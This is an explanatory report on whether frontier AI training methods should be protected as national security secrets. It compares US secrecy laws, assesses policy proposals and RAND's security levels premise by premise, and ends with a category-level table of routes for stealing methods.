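# Proposals to treat frontier AI training methods as national security secrets

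## Training methods, model weights and the kinds of legal secrecy

Frontier AI models are the most capable artificial intelligence systems of their day. The few companies that build them, the best known of which are American, keep much of what they know secret for commercial reasons. Some American analysts and officials think this commercial secrecy is too weak. They argue that the methods for training the strongest models matter to national security much as weapons designs do, and that the United States should protect them through classification or something close to it. Others doubt that this would work or that it would do more good than harm. The dispute depends on what kind of secrecy is meant, because American law has several secrecy regimes with rather little in common.

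A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, starts as a long list of more or less random numbers. To train it, a company feeds it text, checks its predictions of what comes next, and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve later predictions. Specialised chips repeat this for weeks or months. The final numbers, called weights, make up the finished model. The model's quality depends largely on three inputs: computing power, data, and algorithms, which here means everything the builders know about using the other two well. The proposals for secrecy mainly concern that know-how.

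### What counts as an algorithmic secret

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report published on 20 July by the non-profit research organisation RAND, defines an "algorithmic insight" as a novel technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves an AI system, for instance by making it cheaper to train or better at its tasks. An algorithmic secret is an insight that its owner has not published. The definition covers both the idea and the working code that implements it. It excludes model weights, raw data and knowledge common across the field, such as backpropagation (the standard procedure for working out how to adjust each number in a model), unless a company has built that common knowledge into its own implementation.

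Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sort these methods into three groups, according to the stage at which a developer applies them.

Training-time methods shape the main training run. They include the model's internal architecture, the choice and cleaning of data, and the arithmetic that keeps the run stable. In 2022, for example, researchers found that many developers had been training models that were too large on too little text, and that a smaller model trained on more text often performs better with the same computing power. Researchers call this result "Chinchilla", after the model that Google's DeepMind laboratory built to test it.

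Post-training methods are applied after the main training run and usually cost little by comparison. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People write good answers for the model to imitate, then compare several of the model's own answers and mark which they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to predict which answer people would prefer. The developer then trains the original model further to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. RLHF is a large part of why a chatbot answers a question instead of continuing the text with more questions.

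Methods for running a model make it faster or cheaper to use, or improve its answers. In speculative decoding, for example, a small, fast model drafts the next few words and the large model checks them, which takes less time than having the large model generate every word.

These groups overlap. The RAND report lists distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one, both as a training-time method and as a way to run models more cheaply. It lists chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, under both post-training and running models. Every example had to be public for RAND to print it, so the list shows only the kind of method a laboratory might now be keeping secret.

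Algorithmic improvements like these together halved the computing power that language models needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, according to a study that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite. That figure is an average across the whole field, and they do not estimate what the theft of any particular method would be worth.

### How a method differs from a file of weights

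Model weights are easy to identify because they make up one very large file, which a company can keep on a few well-defended servers. RAND's earlier report on protecting weights, from 2024, could therefore include a simple rule even at a modest level of protection, which was to store weights only on servers and never on a laptop. That rule removes whole categories of attack.

Training methods are harder to isolate than model weights because they are spread across source code on developers' machines, design documents, chat messages, slides for management, and the memories of the people who worked on them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend that organisations centralise what they can, but they think complete isolation is extremely difficult and possibly infeasible. Stealing a method also takes far less time and equipment, since a few sentences or a glimpse of a screen may be enough to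 reveal it, while copying a weight file means moving a great deal of data past its defences.

Stealing a method also gives the thief something different from stealing weights. Someone who steals a frontier model's weights can run the model at once, given the hardware, and adapt it without doing any research. A stolen method does not provide a working system, but the thief can adapt it to their own equipment and use it to improve each model they train afterwards. For this reason, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider some methods more valuable strategically than any single model. They add, however, that a training recipe is of little direct use to someone without the chips, data and engineers to carry it out. Such a person could still sell it to someone better equipped, or use it to close one specific gap.

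An expert who has a model's weights can sometimes work out from them how the developer built the model, so protecting training methods partly depends on protecting the weights. RAND's scheme therefore adds protection for methods on top of protection for weights.

### Six properties, and what they mean for one method

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use six properties to describe how algorithmic secrets differ. Size, access, medium and observability affect how hard a method is to protect, while transferability and shelf life affect how much an adversary would want it. RLHF is a convenient test case because its history is public and they use it in a thought experiment, in which an adversary obtains the core technique before anyone publishes it. The adversary would have had no model to run, but could have greatly improved every language model it went on to train. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues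 do not take RLHF through the six properties one by one, so most of what follows about it is inferred from their definitions.

A method's size is the amount of information someone would have to take to steal it. Smaller and simpler methods are harder to secure. The central idea of RLHF takes a few sentences to state, and any engineer who understood it could leave with it memorized. The working version is much bigger, because it includes tools for collecting comparisons, instructions for the people making them, code for the reward model, and the settings that keep the last stage of training from going wrong. RAND's report notes that the choice of algorithm for that last stage can materially affect the quality of the result. A thief who took only the idea would have the most important part but would still have a lot of engineering to do.

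Access concerns how many people need the method to do their jobs. A small team can keep some methods to itself, but RLHF is hard to restrict in this way because it involves several groups. Engineers run the training, other staff organise the comparisons, and the people who make them, often outside contractors, see at least what the developer asks them to do.

A training method's medium is where it is held, which determines how it can be stolen. A recipe for RLHF would exist simultaneously as code that a hacker could copy, documents that a visitor could photograph, and knowledge that a friendly stranger at a conference could draw out in conversation. Blocking one of these routes leaves the others open, which is why the RAND report does not assign particular safeguards to particular types of method.

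Observability is the extent to which outsiders can detect a method from the finished system's behaviour. RLHF is probably moderately observable. Anyone who talked to a model trained this way would notice that it followed instructions unusually well, and a specialist might guess that human judgements had gone into it. Conversation alone would reveal much less about how the developer had collected those judgements or which algorithm it had used. A subtle training trick, by contrast, may leave no visible trace, while the whole industry could see the idea of a "reasoning" model, one that works through a problem at length before it answers, as soon as the first such product went on sale.

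RLHF scores very high on transferability, which measures how easily a method carries over to other models, hardware or tasks. The thought experiment depends on this, because an adversary could have reused the technique with each new generation of models.

Shelf life is harder to judge, because it depends on whether better methods will overtake this one and how long it will be before somebody else discovers it independently. RLHF has remained in use for years, but researchers have since found alternatives such as direct preference optimisation, which trains on the same sort of comparisons without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning stage. A secret version of RLHF would presumably have lost some of its advantage once rivals had this alternative. Nobody can say how soon another laboratory would have thought of RLHF if its inventors had kept it secret. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues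 expect some methods to give an advantage for weeks and others for years.

The 20 AI and security specialists whom RAND consulted from May 2025 found no strong link between how valuable a training method is and how long it takes to explain, so the most valuable methods are not necessarily the easiest to defend. Participants in RAND's workshop thought the transformer, the 2017 architecture that most language models still use, was so compact that it could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. This evidence is expert judgement, not a count of actual leaks. The reasoning is still hard to fault, since the length of an explanation has no obvious connection with its usefulness.

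### Four kinds of legal secrecy

RAND's report lets each developer choose which methods deserve protection. Under American law, the choice may belong to the owner, an official or Congress, depending on the kind of secrecy.

A trade secret is valuable business information whose owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The definition in the U.S. Code covers methods, techniques, processes and code, written down or not. The owner decides what to treat as a trade secret by guarding it, and a court reviews that decision only if a case arises. Under the Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret*, a model instruction for juries in the western states, jurors consider whether the information really was secret and whether the owner took reasonable measures to keep it so. The law binds people who acquire the secret by improper means, such as theft or bribery, and people who disclose it in breach of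 a duty. A rival may lawfully work out the same method independently or by taking a product apart. An owner can sue for damages and for an order against further use, although the order cannot stop a person from taking a new job. Theft can also be a crime, with a maximum of ten years in prison under *18 U.S.C. § 1832. Theft of trade secrets*. The maximum is 15 years for economic espionage, in which the thief means to benefit a foreign government (Congressional Research Service, 2014).

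Export-controlled technology is know-how that a person may not send abroad, or share with certain foreigners, without a government licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides which technologies need one, and its rules bind both companies and individuals. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, giving controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export, which lawyers call a "deemed export". A conversation or a look at the plans is enough, according to *Deemed Export*, guidance from SLAC, a physics laboratory at Stanford. BIS's *Deemed Exports* exempts permanent residents and people with protected status, such as refugees. The control therefore depends on the listener's nationality and immigration status, and two American citizens in California may discuss a controlled method freely. For wilful violations,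 the U.S. Code's *§ 4819. Penalties* provides for up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. Civil penalties include the loss of export rights and a fine of $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The government generally raises the maximum each year with inflation, according to the University of Rochester's *Violations / Penalties*.

Classified information is information that the US government has formally marked Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, according to how much damage its disclosure could do. The rules come from the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). ISOO, the office that oversees classification, still treated the order as the governing text in August 2026, in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions*. The president, the vice president, agency heads and officials to whom they delegate the power decide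 what to classify. They may classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced for it, and they must be able to identify or describe the damage disclosure would cause. The duty of secrecy falls mainly on employees and contractors whom the government has cleared to see the material. Someone who discloses it can lose that access, and often their career. Prosecutors usually use the Espionage Act, a 1917 law on defence information, which carries up to ten years in prison for most leaks and heavier sentences for passing material to a foreign government.

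Restricted Data is the category of nuclear information that the Atomic Energy Act makes secret by law. It covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of nuclear material for them, and the use of that material to generate energy. People call this information "born secret" because it is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produced it, without an official having to mark it. Officials decide only what to release. On its wording, the Act therefore binds everyone, including private scientists who have never worked for the government. Disclosure carries up to ten years in prison if the person has reason to believe that it will harm the United States or help a foreign nation, and up to life if the person intends either result.

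| Kind of secrecy | Who decides | Whom it binds | Consequences of disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secret | The owner, subject to a court's later judgement | People who obtain it improperly or owe a duty of secrecy | Damages and court orders; up to 10 years in prison for theft, 15 for economic espionage |
| Export-controlled technology | The Commerce Department | Anyone who would send it abroad or release it to a foreign person without a licence | Civil fines and loss of export rights; up to 20 years in prison if wilful |
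| Classified information | The president and authorised officials | Mainly employees and contractors with access | Loss of access; usually up to 10 years in prison, more for passing it to a foreign government |
| Restricted Data | Congress, by statute; officials decide only on release | Everyone, on the Act's wording | Up to 10 years in prison, or life, depending on intent |

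## What is proposed, and the argument for it premise by premise

American companies already guard their training methods as trade secrets. The proposals would all give the government a larger role in security, ranging from offering advice that companies may decline to running or securing a project itself. Some explicitly cover training methods, while others cover model weights or AI technology in general.

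### From voluntary help to a government project

Federal policy in 2026 is at the mild end of the range. President Trump's executive order of 2 June tells agencies to set up a voluntary framework for working with the developers of certain frontier models. According to a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026), the order also frames AI policy partly around protecting American intellectual property from adversaries. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued the same month, gives the Pentagon, the Department of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles code-breaking and cybersecurity, 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" private companies. Officials may share intelligence about threats, stage joint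 mock attacks, and help companies vet their staff and protect their data centres.

This part of the memorandum names only one threat, the distillation attack, in which someone trains a model on the answers of another company's model without permission. It does not mention training methods or weights. Elsewhere, the memorandum defines AI security as protecting the confidentiality of everything from data pipelines to finished models, so an agency could choose to offer help with methods.

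Helen Toner has twice told Congress that training methods matter to national security, but she has mostly recommended cooperation to protect them. She leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. In May 2025 she told a House subcommittee, in a written statement that CSET published, that the government has a critical national security interest in protecting the trade secrets of leading AI companies and another in understanding what those companies are building. According to the hearing record, the House Judiciary Committee's *Protecting Our Edge* (2025), a congressman asked her whether cooperation between companies and the government should be compulsory. "No, most likely not," she answered.

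A year later Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, sorted the companies' secrets into finished models, algorithmic secrets, training data and hardware. She said that people in the field generally put the weights of finished models first, and that algorithmic secrets often move between companies and countries when researchers change jobs. She asked Congress for more sharing of threat intelligence, antitrust guidance that would let companies defend themselves together, and fewer legal obstacles to vetting and monitoring staff. She also warned companies not to use intellectual property as an excuse to withhold safety information, since test results and risk assessments overlap very little with the recipes that rivals want.

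In *The Hidden AI Frontier*, AI policy researchers Delaney and Acharya (2025) argue that the government should require companies to disclose more about their most capable unreleased models and their security plans. They also suggest that security clearances for key staff might be appropriate. They are mainly concerned with the unreleased models themselves, which adversaries could steal or sabotage before the public knows they exist.

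Arnold (2025) introduces classification in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, an essay for the defence website War on the Rocks. He is a political scientist who has written books about the harms of excessive government secrecy. He proposes three tiers, based on factors such as a model's capacity to plan and act without supervision. Low-risk models would remain unregulated. Developers of intermediate-risk models would have to publish safety information, while the state would enforce secrecy for especially sensitive assets such as weights, novel algorithms and architectures. For high-risk models he wants government-audited data centres, staff with security clearances, and a new classification system that treats both the models and the methods to build them as state secrets. Private companies would still do the work, and he thinks a full "Manhattan Project-like program" may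 not be necessary.

Arnold's tiers apply to models, but a company may use the same method in a harmless model and a dangerous one, and may well have invented it for the harmless one. Somebody would have to decide when the method became secret and what to do about everyone who already knew it, and Arnold does not address either question.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, put training methods at the centre of the debate in "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. He names two assets to protect, weights and algorithmic secrets, and compares them to the blueprints of bombers and nuclear submarines. He argues that weights will matter most once a company has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system as capable as human experts across most fields, but that the methods need the same protection years earlier because companies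 are working out now how to build it. He thinks ordinary good security practice would stop much of the current spying, but that companies would need government help to withstand an all-out effort by a foreign state.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2024 report to Congress recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to acquire AGI. The recommendation aimed to get the technology first, and the comparison with the atomic bomb at most implied secrecy about methods. For *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) spent a year studying how the government could secure such a project and conducted more than 100 interviews. They want a new data centre with security built in from the start, operations to disrupt rival projects abroad, and a chain of command like the one for nuclear weapons. They discuss stolen weights and the laboratories' intellectual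 property in general, which would include methods, but unlike Aschenbrenner they do not single methods out.

The proposals for the state to enforce secrecy specifically about training methods come mainly from Aschenbrenner and Arnold. The White House has so far offered companies help on terms close to those Toner recommends.

### The argument in five premises

None of these authors sets out the whole argument in order, although Aschenbrenner comes close. Put together from their writings, it has five premises:

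1. The unpublished methods of the leading American companies are worth a large multiple of computing power.
2. Foreign rivals, above all China, will try to steal them.
3. A rival that stole them could put them to use.
4. Without theft, the rival would not find them soon.
5. The companies will not protect them well enough alone.

The conclusion is that the government should protect frontier AI training methods. It depends on all five premises, because secrecy achieves little if the methods are worth little or if rivals will have them next year anyway. It also depends on state protection working and doing more good than harm.

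Some proposals require more confidence in the premises than others. Voluntary help imposes little burden, so it makes sense even if the premises are only fairly likely. A law that made training methods state secrets would change the lives of thousands of researchers, so justifying it requires much stronger versions of the same claims.

### What a lead in methods is worth in computing power

The usual way to value a method is to ask how many extra chips would give the same benefit. Researchers speak of effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. A company that doubles its efficiency can do with 10,000 chips what used to take 20,000.

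Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an eight-month halving time for 2012 to 2023. At that rate, if one company's methods are *m* months ahead of another's, each of its chips does the work of 2^(*m*/8) of the other's. An 18-month lead is 2.25 halvings, which makes each chip about 4.8 times as effective. A rival that stole methods 18 months ahead of its own could use 10,000 chips as if they were about 48,000.

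Efficiency may now be improving faster. Ho and colleagues, in an estimate from December 2025, put the gain at about six times a year, though the figure is very uncertain. At that rate an 18-month lead is worth 6 to the power 1.5, or about 15 times as many chips. The value of a lead grows quickly with its length:

| Lead in methods | Multiple if the compute needed halves every eight months | Multiple if efficiency grows sixfold a year |
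|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 12 months | 2.8 | 6 |
| 18 months | 4.8 | 15 |
| 24 months | 8 | 36 |

Aschenbrenner thinks the advantage could be larger, worth 10 to 100 times the computing power, if American companies kept their secrets. But he estimates that methods improve by only about half an order of magnitude a year, or a little over threefold. At that pace a tenfold advantage takes two years to build up and a hundredfold advantage takes four, so his range assumes either a lead of several years or large gains from techniques he counts separately, such as better post-training. He also guessed that American export controls on advanced chips might triple the cost of computing for Chinese companies. On his figures, a leak of one year's progress in methods would cancel that out.

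These calculations assume that the thief has none of the methods already, which is rarely true. The eight-month figure comes from a period when companies and universities published most of what they found. A rival could read those papers, so theft would give it only the unpublished part. A company 18 months into a new line of work may have published some of it or seen others do so. Suppose that half of the improvement, counted in halvings, is already public. The stolen half is then worth 2.2 times as many chips instead of 4.8, or 3.8 times instead of 15 at the faster rate.

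Aschenbrenner answers that the public share is shrinking. He writes that nearly all progress at the frontier now happens inside a few companies, and that the leading ones have stopped publishing it. The old average is therefore a poor guide to what a company holds back today, and could be too low or too high. He also argues that more chips cannot replace some methods. In 2024 he expected developers to run out of text to train on, after which more computing power would not help without a new kind of training.

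A rival that stole 18 months of training methods but bought no new chips would make up only about seven months of the leaders' combined progress in computing power and efficiency. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computing power used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year and efficiency about threefold, so effective compute has grown roughly 15-fold a year. The stolen methods would give the rival only the efficiency gains, which multiply effective compute by about 4.8 over 18 months. At their combined pace, the leaders gain that much in about seven months. Gaining seven months could still matter a great deal in a close race.

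The first premise therefore seems sound if the lead in unpublished methods is a year or more, but weak if it is a few months.

### Whether rivals will try to steal methods

Few people in this debate doubt that Chinese intelligence services want American AI technology. Nicholas Andersen, a former cybersecurity official at the Department of Energy, told the House Judiciary Committee hearing that they use hacking, recruited insiders, deceptive investments and academic partnerships to get it, and he cited indictments and intelligence assessments as confirmation. There is much less evidence about training methods in particular.

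The clearest public case is from 2023, when a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information about how the company develops its technology. Toner counts this as a theft of algorithmic secrets, but Delaney and Acharya note that the hacker had no known ties to a foreign government. Other cases mainly involve chips or data rather than training methods. In January 2026, a jury convicted the engineer Linwei Ding of taking trade secrets from Google that largely concerned its AI chips. In the spring of 2026, hackers took four terabytes from Mercor, which supplies leading American developers with training data, and much of what they took may be useful for training models.

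Harris and Harris go much further and write that China has "almost certainly" penetrated all the frontier laboratories. They rely on interviews with unnamed insiders, one of whom told them that colleagues joked about being "the leading Chinese AI lab". They also list public incidents, such as emails that a Chinese hacking group sent to trick OpenAI employees. These incidents make penetration plausible but fall well short of showing it at every laboratory. Some of the most quoted language in this debate has even less evidence behind it. Arnold repeats the phrase that the laboratories are "the security equivalent of swiss cheese", which appears in a comment by the investor Marc Andreessen that Aschenbrenner also quotes. Andreessen said he was assuming that China downloads all American AI research every night.

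Few cases of foreign states stealing training methods have come to light, which could mean that such theft is not happening on a large scale, but it would also be unusually hard to notice. Someone can pass on a method in conversation, which leaves no record, and a company that discovers a theft has good reasons to keep quiet. The public learned of the 2023 breach at OpenAI only in July 2024, from the *New York Times*. Evidence would therefore be scarce even if theft were common, but this does not show whether it is.

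Some forecasters have tried to fill the gap with estimates. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point to Romeo Dean's security forecast of April 2025, part of the AI 2027 project. In the project's scenario, Chinese agents regularly take algorithmic secrets from a fictional American company and then, early in 2027, steal the weights of one of its best models. The scenario describes what its writers thought likely, so it is not evidence of what has happened, and its rate of theft depends on their judgement of how hard China will try.

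That judgement is the uncertain part. Aschenbrenner himself thought in 2024 that the Chinese government did not yet appreciate the importance of AGI and was not making its most extreme efforts to steal it, though he expected this to change within a few years. There is good evidence of ordinary industrial espionage against AI companies, but the all-out campaign that would justify military-grade secrecy is still only a reasonable prediction.

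### Whether a thief could use what it stole

Chinese companies are short of the chips they would need to use a stolen method. Toner told the House subcommittee in 2025 that access to computing power was America's biggest advantage. She said the chief executive of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, had called computing power his main limitation.

The shortage limits what a thief can do, but a stolen method is still useful because better methods multiply the effect of whatever computing power a company has. A rival might have a fifth as many chips as the American leader and methods that are 18 months older. At the slower rate in the table, its effective compute would be one fifth divided by 4.8, or about 4% of the leader's. Stealing the leader's methods would raise that to 20%. The rival would still be far behind, but only because it has fewer chips, and it may be able to partly make up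 for that by using more of them for a single project or running them for longer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also write that stolen insights can help a country offset its disadvantage in hardware. The shortage is a much stronger objection when the thief is a small group with hardly any chips.

Unwritten know-how is a bigger obstacle. Code shows what a company ended up doing, but usually not which experiments failed, or which warning signs during a training run are harmless and which mean the engineers should stop. Much of the code will also be specific to the company's own chips and software. A rival with the files might spend months getting them to work, and could not be sure whether a poor result meant the method was bad or the rival had missed something.

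Aschenbrenner's own writing supports this objection. He thinks the secrets are defensible because probably only dozens of people at a laboratory need to know the key details of implementing a given breakthrough, even if many more know the basic idea. If the details matter that much, someone who overhears the idea at a party has only part of the secret. But he also compares AI methods with the strategies of trading firms, whose staff have told him that an hour's conversation could wipe out their employer's advantage. Some methods may be hard to use without the details while others can be given away in a conversation, and the report by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues has examples of each kind.

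A rival can also get unwritten know-how by hiring the people who have it. Aschenbrenner worries that a Chinese laboratory could offer a researcher at an American company $100 million, and a researcher with years of experience would bring much of that know-how.

These obstacles matter less to a more skilled rival. China's leading companies have skilled engineers. Toner calls them genuinely innovative, and Harris and Harris call the companies serious contenders even without espionage, so they could probably make good use of most stolen methods. But a company that can quickly understand and adapt someone else's method is also fairly likely to invent something similar itself, which weakens the next step in the argument. Secrecy would benefit the United States most against a rival that could use its methods but not discover them. Some rivals may fit that description for some methods, particularly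 ones that take very large and expensive experiments to discover but little computing power to use.

### Whether rivals would find the methods anyway

The best-known test is the reasoning model. OpenAI released a preview of its first one, o1, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released its own, DeepSeek-R1, about four months later. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, public reports and technical documents suggest that R1 and an earlier DeepSeek model were competitive with leading American models on several benchmarks, although DeepSeek used about a tenth of the computing power.

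The facts of this episode don't support either of the conclusions people have drawn from it very well. At the House Judiciary Committee hearing, the subcommittee's chairman, Darrell Issa, treated it as plain evidence of theft and said that DeepSeek's system contained models taken from OpenAI. Others take it as proof that methods cannot stay secret.

The short gap does not show that DeepSeek stole anything. OpenAI had said publicly that it trained the model to produce long chains of reasoning using reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. That was enough for a capable team to know which approach to try. DeepSeek's progress would have looked more suspicious if it had not published a paper explaining how it trained R1, which let outside researchers examine and try the method.

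The gap also does not show that DeepSeek discovered the idea independently. Its researchers might already have been working on it, but by September 2024 they knew that someone had succeeded, which is valuable information because it shows a company that the effort is worth the money. The four months cover only the time from OpenAI's announcement to DeepSeek's release. OpenAI had been developing the method before it had a product, so its real lead was longer by an amount that outsiders do not know.

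The claim that R1 was very cheap also needs qualifying. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of the model that preceded R1, and said that this excluded earlier research and experiments. Analysts cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. According to Toner, DeepSeek trained the system on many chips that it had imported before the United States tightened its export controls in 2023. The episode is therefore evidence of what a well-equipped laboratory can do after a rival has revealed an idea, but it is little evidence about small laboratories or ideas that nobody has revealed.

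This distinction matters for secrecy because releasing a reasoning model revealed the idea behind it. If OpenAI had kept its reasoning models for internal use, DeepSeek might have taken much longer to follow. Delaney and Acharya think companies will increasingly keep models internal. In 2025, for example, an OpenAI model performed at gold-medal level in a leading mathematics competition, and the company did not plan to release it for months. As AI systems become better at AI research, companies have more reason to reserve their best ones for their own engineers. Supporters of secrecy can therefore argue that the DeepSeek case dates from a time when companies sold new ideas almost as soon as they had them, and that methods will stay exclusive for longer in future. However, companies give up revenue by holding models back, and they need a great deal of money.

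Rivals can also learn from a model's outputs without knowing how its developer trained it. In a practice called distillation, they ask the model many questions through the ordinary paid service and use the answers as training data. In 2026 the American developer Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges that it judged to be attempts to distil its models. OpenAI and Google released similar but less detailed reports. Toner told the Senate that all three American companies regarded such distillation as a breach of their terms of service, because the purpose was to build competing products.

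These reports are the best documented evidence that Chinese companies are taking what they can from American models, but they fit poorly with the argument for keeping training methods secret. Distillation, the one threat the White House memorandum names, uses a model's outputs, so it would work just as well if every training method were classified.

Toner thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies can follow so closely, though she says public information does not show how much it helps. Distillation cannot copy a model wholesale. It is only one part of a longer training process, in which it lets a company speed up or skip some stages. Toner thinks the companies' own research, along with other legitimate and illegitimate sources, matters at least as much. Secrecy could therefore still help somewhat, since a rival that imitates a model's answers still lacks the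 methods used to train it and may need to copy again each time a better model appears.

The most ordinary way for methods to spread is through job changes. At the House hearing, Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, asked whether the biggest risk to trade secrets was that a rival would hire the employees. John Villasenor, a professor of engineering and law at the University of California, Los Angeles, replied that it was one risk among many and that he hoped employees would respect their duties of confidentiality. Under trade secret law, they could both be right, since a researcher who may not disclose an old employer's secrets can still bring along general skill and a sense of which ideas are worth trying. That distinction is hard to enforce when the secret can be stated in a single sentence.

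If researchers move often, a method will probably reach several American companies within a short time, and the more people who know it, the more likely it is to spread abroad. Sceptics conclude that secrecy will fail, while supporters conclude that only rules that bind researchers personally, as classification does, could slow the spread. Who is right depends partly on how many methods spread among American companies without reaching China, and nobody has published a count.

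The 2026 evidence on how long a laboratory's methods stay exclusive is poor for a similar reason. A company that keeps a method secret does not announce when it found it, and a rival that finds the same method has no reason to announce that either. In July, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimated a range from weeks to years, based on judgement. Toner's April testimony describes how quickly Chinese companies follow American ones, but this concerns their models, and is compatible with constant theft of methods, heavy distillation, and good independent research. Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that American companies would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months unless they improved their security, and that without the leaks they could be years ahead. The first half of that prediction is very hard to check, because what has happened since would look much the same whether or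 not the leaks occurred.

This is the weakest of the five premises in the case for state secrecy. It is probably true of some methods, especially those that leave no trace in the finished product, but probably false of the big, simple ideas that everyone can see in a product, which include some of the most valuable.

### Whether companies would protect their methods on their own

AI companies have a reason to guard their methods, since rivals want them. Villasenor told the House hearing that investors in these companies are paying for their trade secrets. Private firms can also keep secrets that are easy to carry away. Aschenbrenner gives the example of trading firms such as Jane Street, which have kept their strategies from competitors without help from the state.

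Delaney and Acharya give three reasons why this incentive is still too weak. Very strong security is expensive and slows research, so a company that pays for it may fall behind one that does not. Some of the work, such as fixing flaws in free software that the whole industry uses, benefits competitors as much as the company that pays for it. And strong security takes years to build, so a company that starts only after a serious theft will be too late. They are writing about unreleased models, but all three reasons also apply to training methods.

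Aschenbrenner also emphasises that when a company loses a method to China, it bears only part of the loss, and the rest falls on the country. He imagines a security measure that slows a laboratory by 10%. A company may refuse it because its American competitors would gain ground. He argues that the United States would still do better if every laboratory accepted it, because a national lead that grows at 90% of full speed is worth far more than one that rivals can steal at once. This is a good argument for a common rule if the slowdown is about 10% and the alternative is losing everything. Both assumptions are his illustrations, however, and the argument would be weaker if secrecy slowed research more or leaks gave away less.

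One former OpenAI researcher gave Harris and Harris a more cynical explanation. He guessed that the company's leaders knew their security was inadequate but expected a light penalty from the government at worst, whereas they would lose their power if they fell behind in the race. Harris and Harris present this as one man's opinion, and he said he had no direct knowledge of what the leaders thought.

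Even a company that wanted to stop a foreign intelligence service might not be able to. The government has classified information about how such services work, and it can investigate job applicants in ways that an employer cannot. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that some of the strongest measures might not be achievable without government involvement. Aschenbrenner cites an unnamed security expert who thought that China could probably still steal the weights of an AGI system after a private crash programme, and that getting the risk below 10% would take something like a government project. He offers no similar estimate for methods. The government's own record is mixed. Aschenbrenner's list of past espionage, which he gives as a warning to the companies, includes the theft of 22 million security clearance files from the US government.

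These points make a strong case that companies need help, but a weaker case that the government should take control, because some of the shortfall comes from laws that Congress or the Justice Department could clarify without making anything secret. Toner reports that company lawyers, fearing antitrust liability, advise against sharing too much about attacks with competitors, and that state employment law may discourage the close vetting and monitoring that would catch an insider. If officials removed those obstacles and shared what they know, companies might protect their methods well enough against most thieves. Christopher Mohr, who heads a software industry association, told the House hearing that legal rights were not the problem and asked for help with cybersecurity, especially for smaller firms.

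At the same hearing, Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, said the witnesses broadly agreed that companies needed better cybersecurity and that the government had some role in it. They differed over how large that role should be. Jensen preferred a small one because he thought limited government had allowed the companies to grow. He described the alternative as sharing that goes from voluntary to "voluntold".

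## What guarding training methods would demand of a laboratory

How large a role the government should play depends partly on what it takes to keep a training method secret and how much of that a company can do alone. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues offer what they call the first systematic roadmap. Each of their insight security levels (ISLs), numbered 1 to 5, describes the protection a laboratory would probably need against one class of attacker, from a lone amateur to the world's best intelligence services.

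### How RAND built the scale

The scale extends the one in RAND's 2024 report on model weights, which defined five classes of attacker and listed ways they might steal a file. Twenty specialists helped the team adapt the scale to training methods. Ten of them met for two days in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten contributed separately. The team also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each and searched the literature for documented thefts.

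Most of the 20 were security professionals. Eight worked in security engineering or security leadership, three knew hardware security, and three specialised in human intelligence, which means getting secrets from people. Only one worked in AI research and one in AI safety, so few of the 20 could say from experience how much a given rule would slow research.

The experts judged, yes or no, whether each route of attack was feasible for each class of attacker and whether defences could stop it. The team combined the answers into scores on a five-point scale, then compared the attackers' score with the defenders' to get a "gap score". If the attackers scored higher on a route, the matching security level was too weak, and if the defenders scored higher, it was stricter than the threat justified. The team adjusted the levels and asked for comments from the participants and from people at the Frontier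 Model Forum, an industry body.

The result is a summary of expert opinion. Nobody tested the levels by attacking a laboratory, and the published report omits the full scores, so outsiders cannot check how much the experts disagreed about any particular route.

### Forty-four routes, many of them through people

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal a method, in nine categories. They took 38 from the report on weights and added six.

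| Category | What it covers | Routes | Of which new for methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Making the company's computers obey an outsider | 3 | 0 |
| Compromising credentials | Misusing passwords and keys that belong to real users | 3 | 0 |
| Undermining access controls | Breaking the system that decides who may see what | 2 | 0 |
| Bypassing access controls | Using a copy or setting that the controls do not cover | 2 | 0 |
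| AI-specific attacks | Exploiting models and the software around them | 5 | 1 |
| Human intelligence | Getting information from people | 7 | 2 |
| Access to data or networks | Watching, listening and intercepting | 9 | 2 |
| Physical access | Reaching devices or workplaces in person | 9 | 1 |
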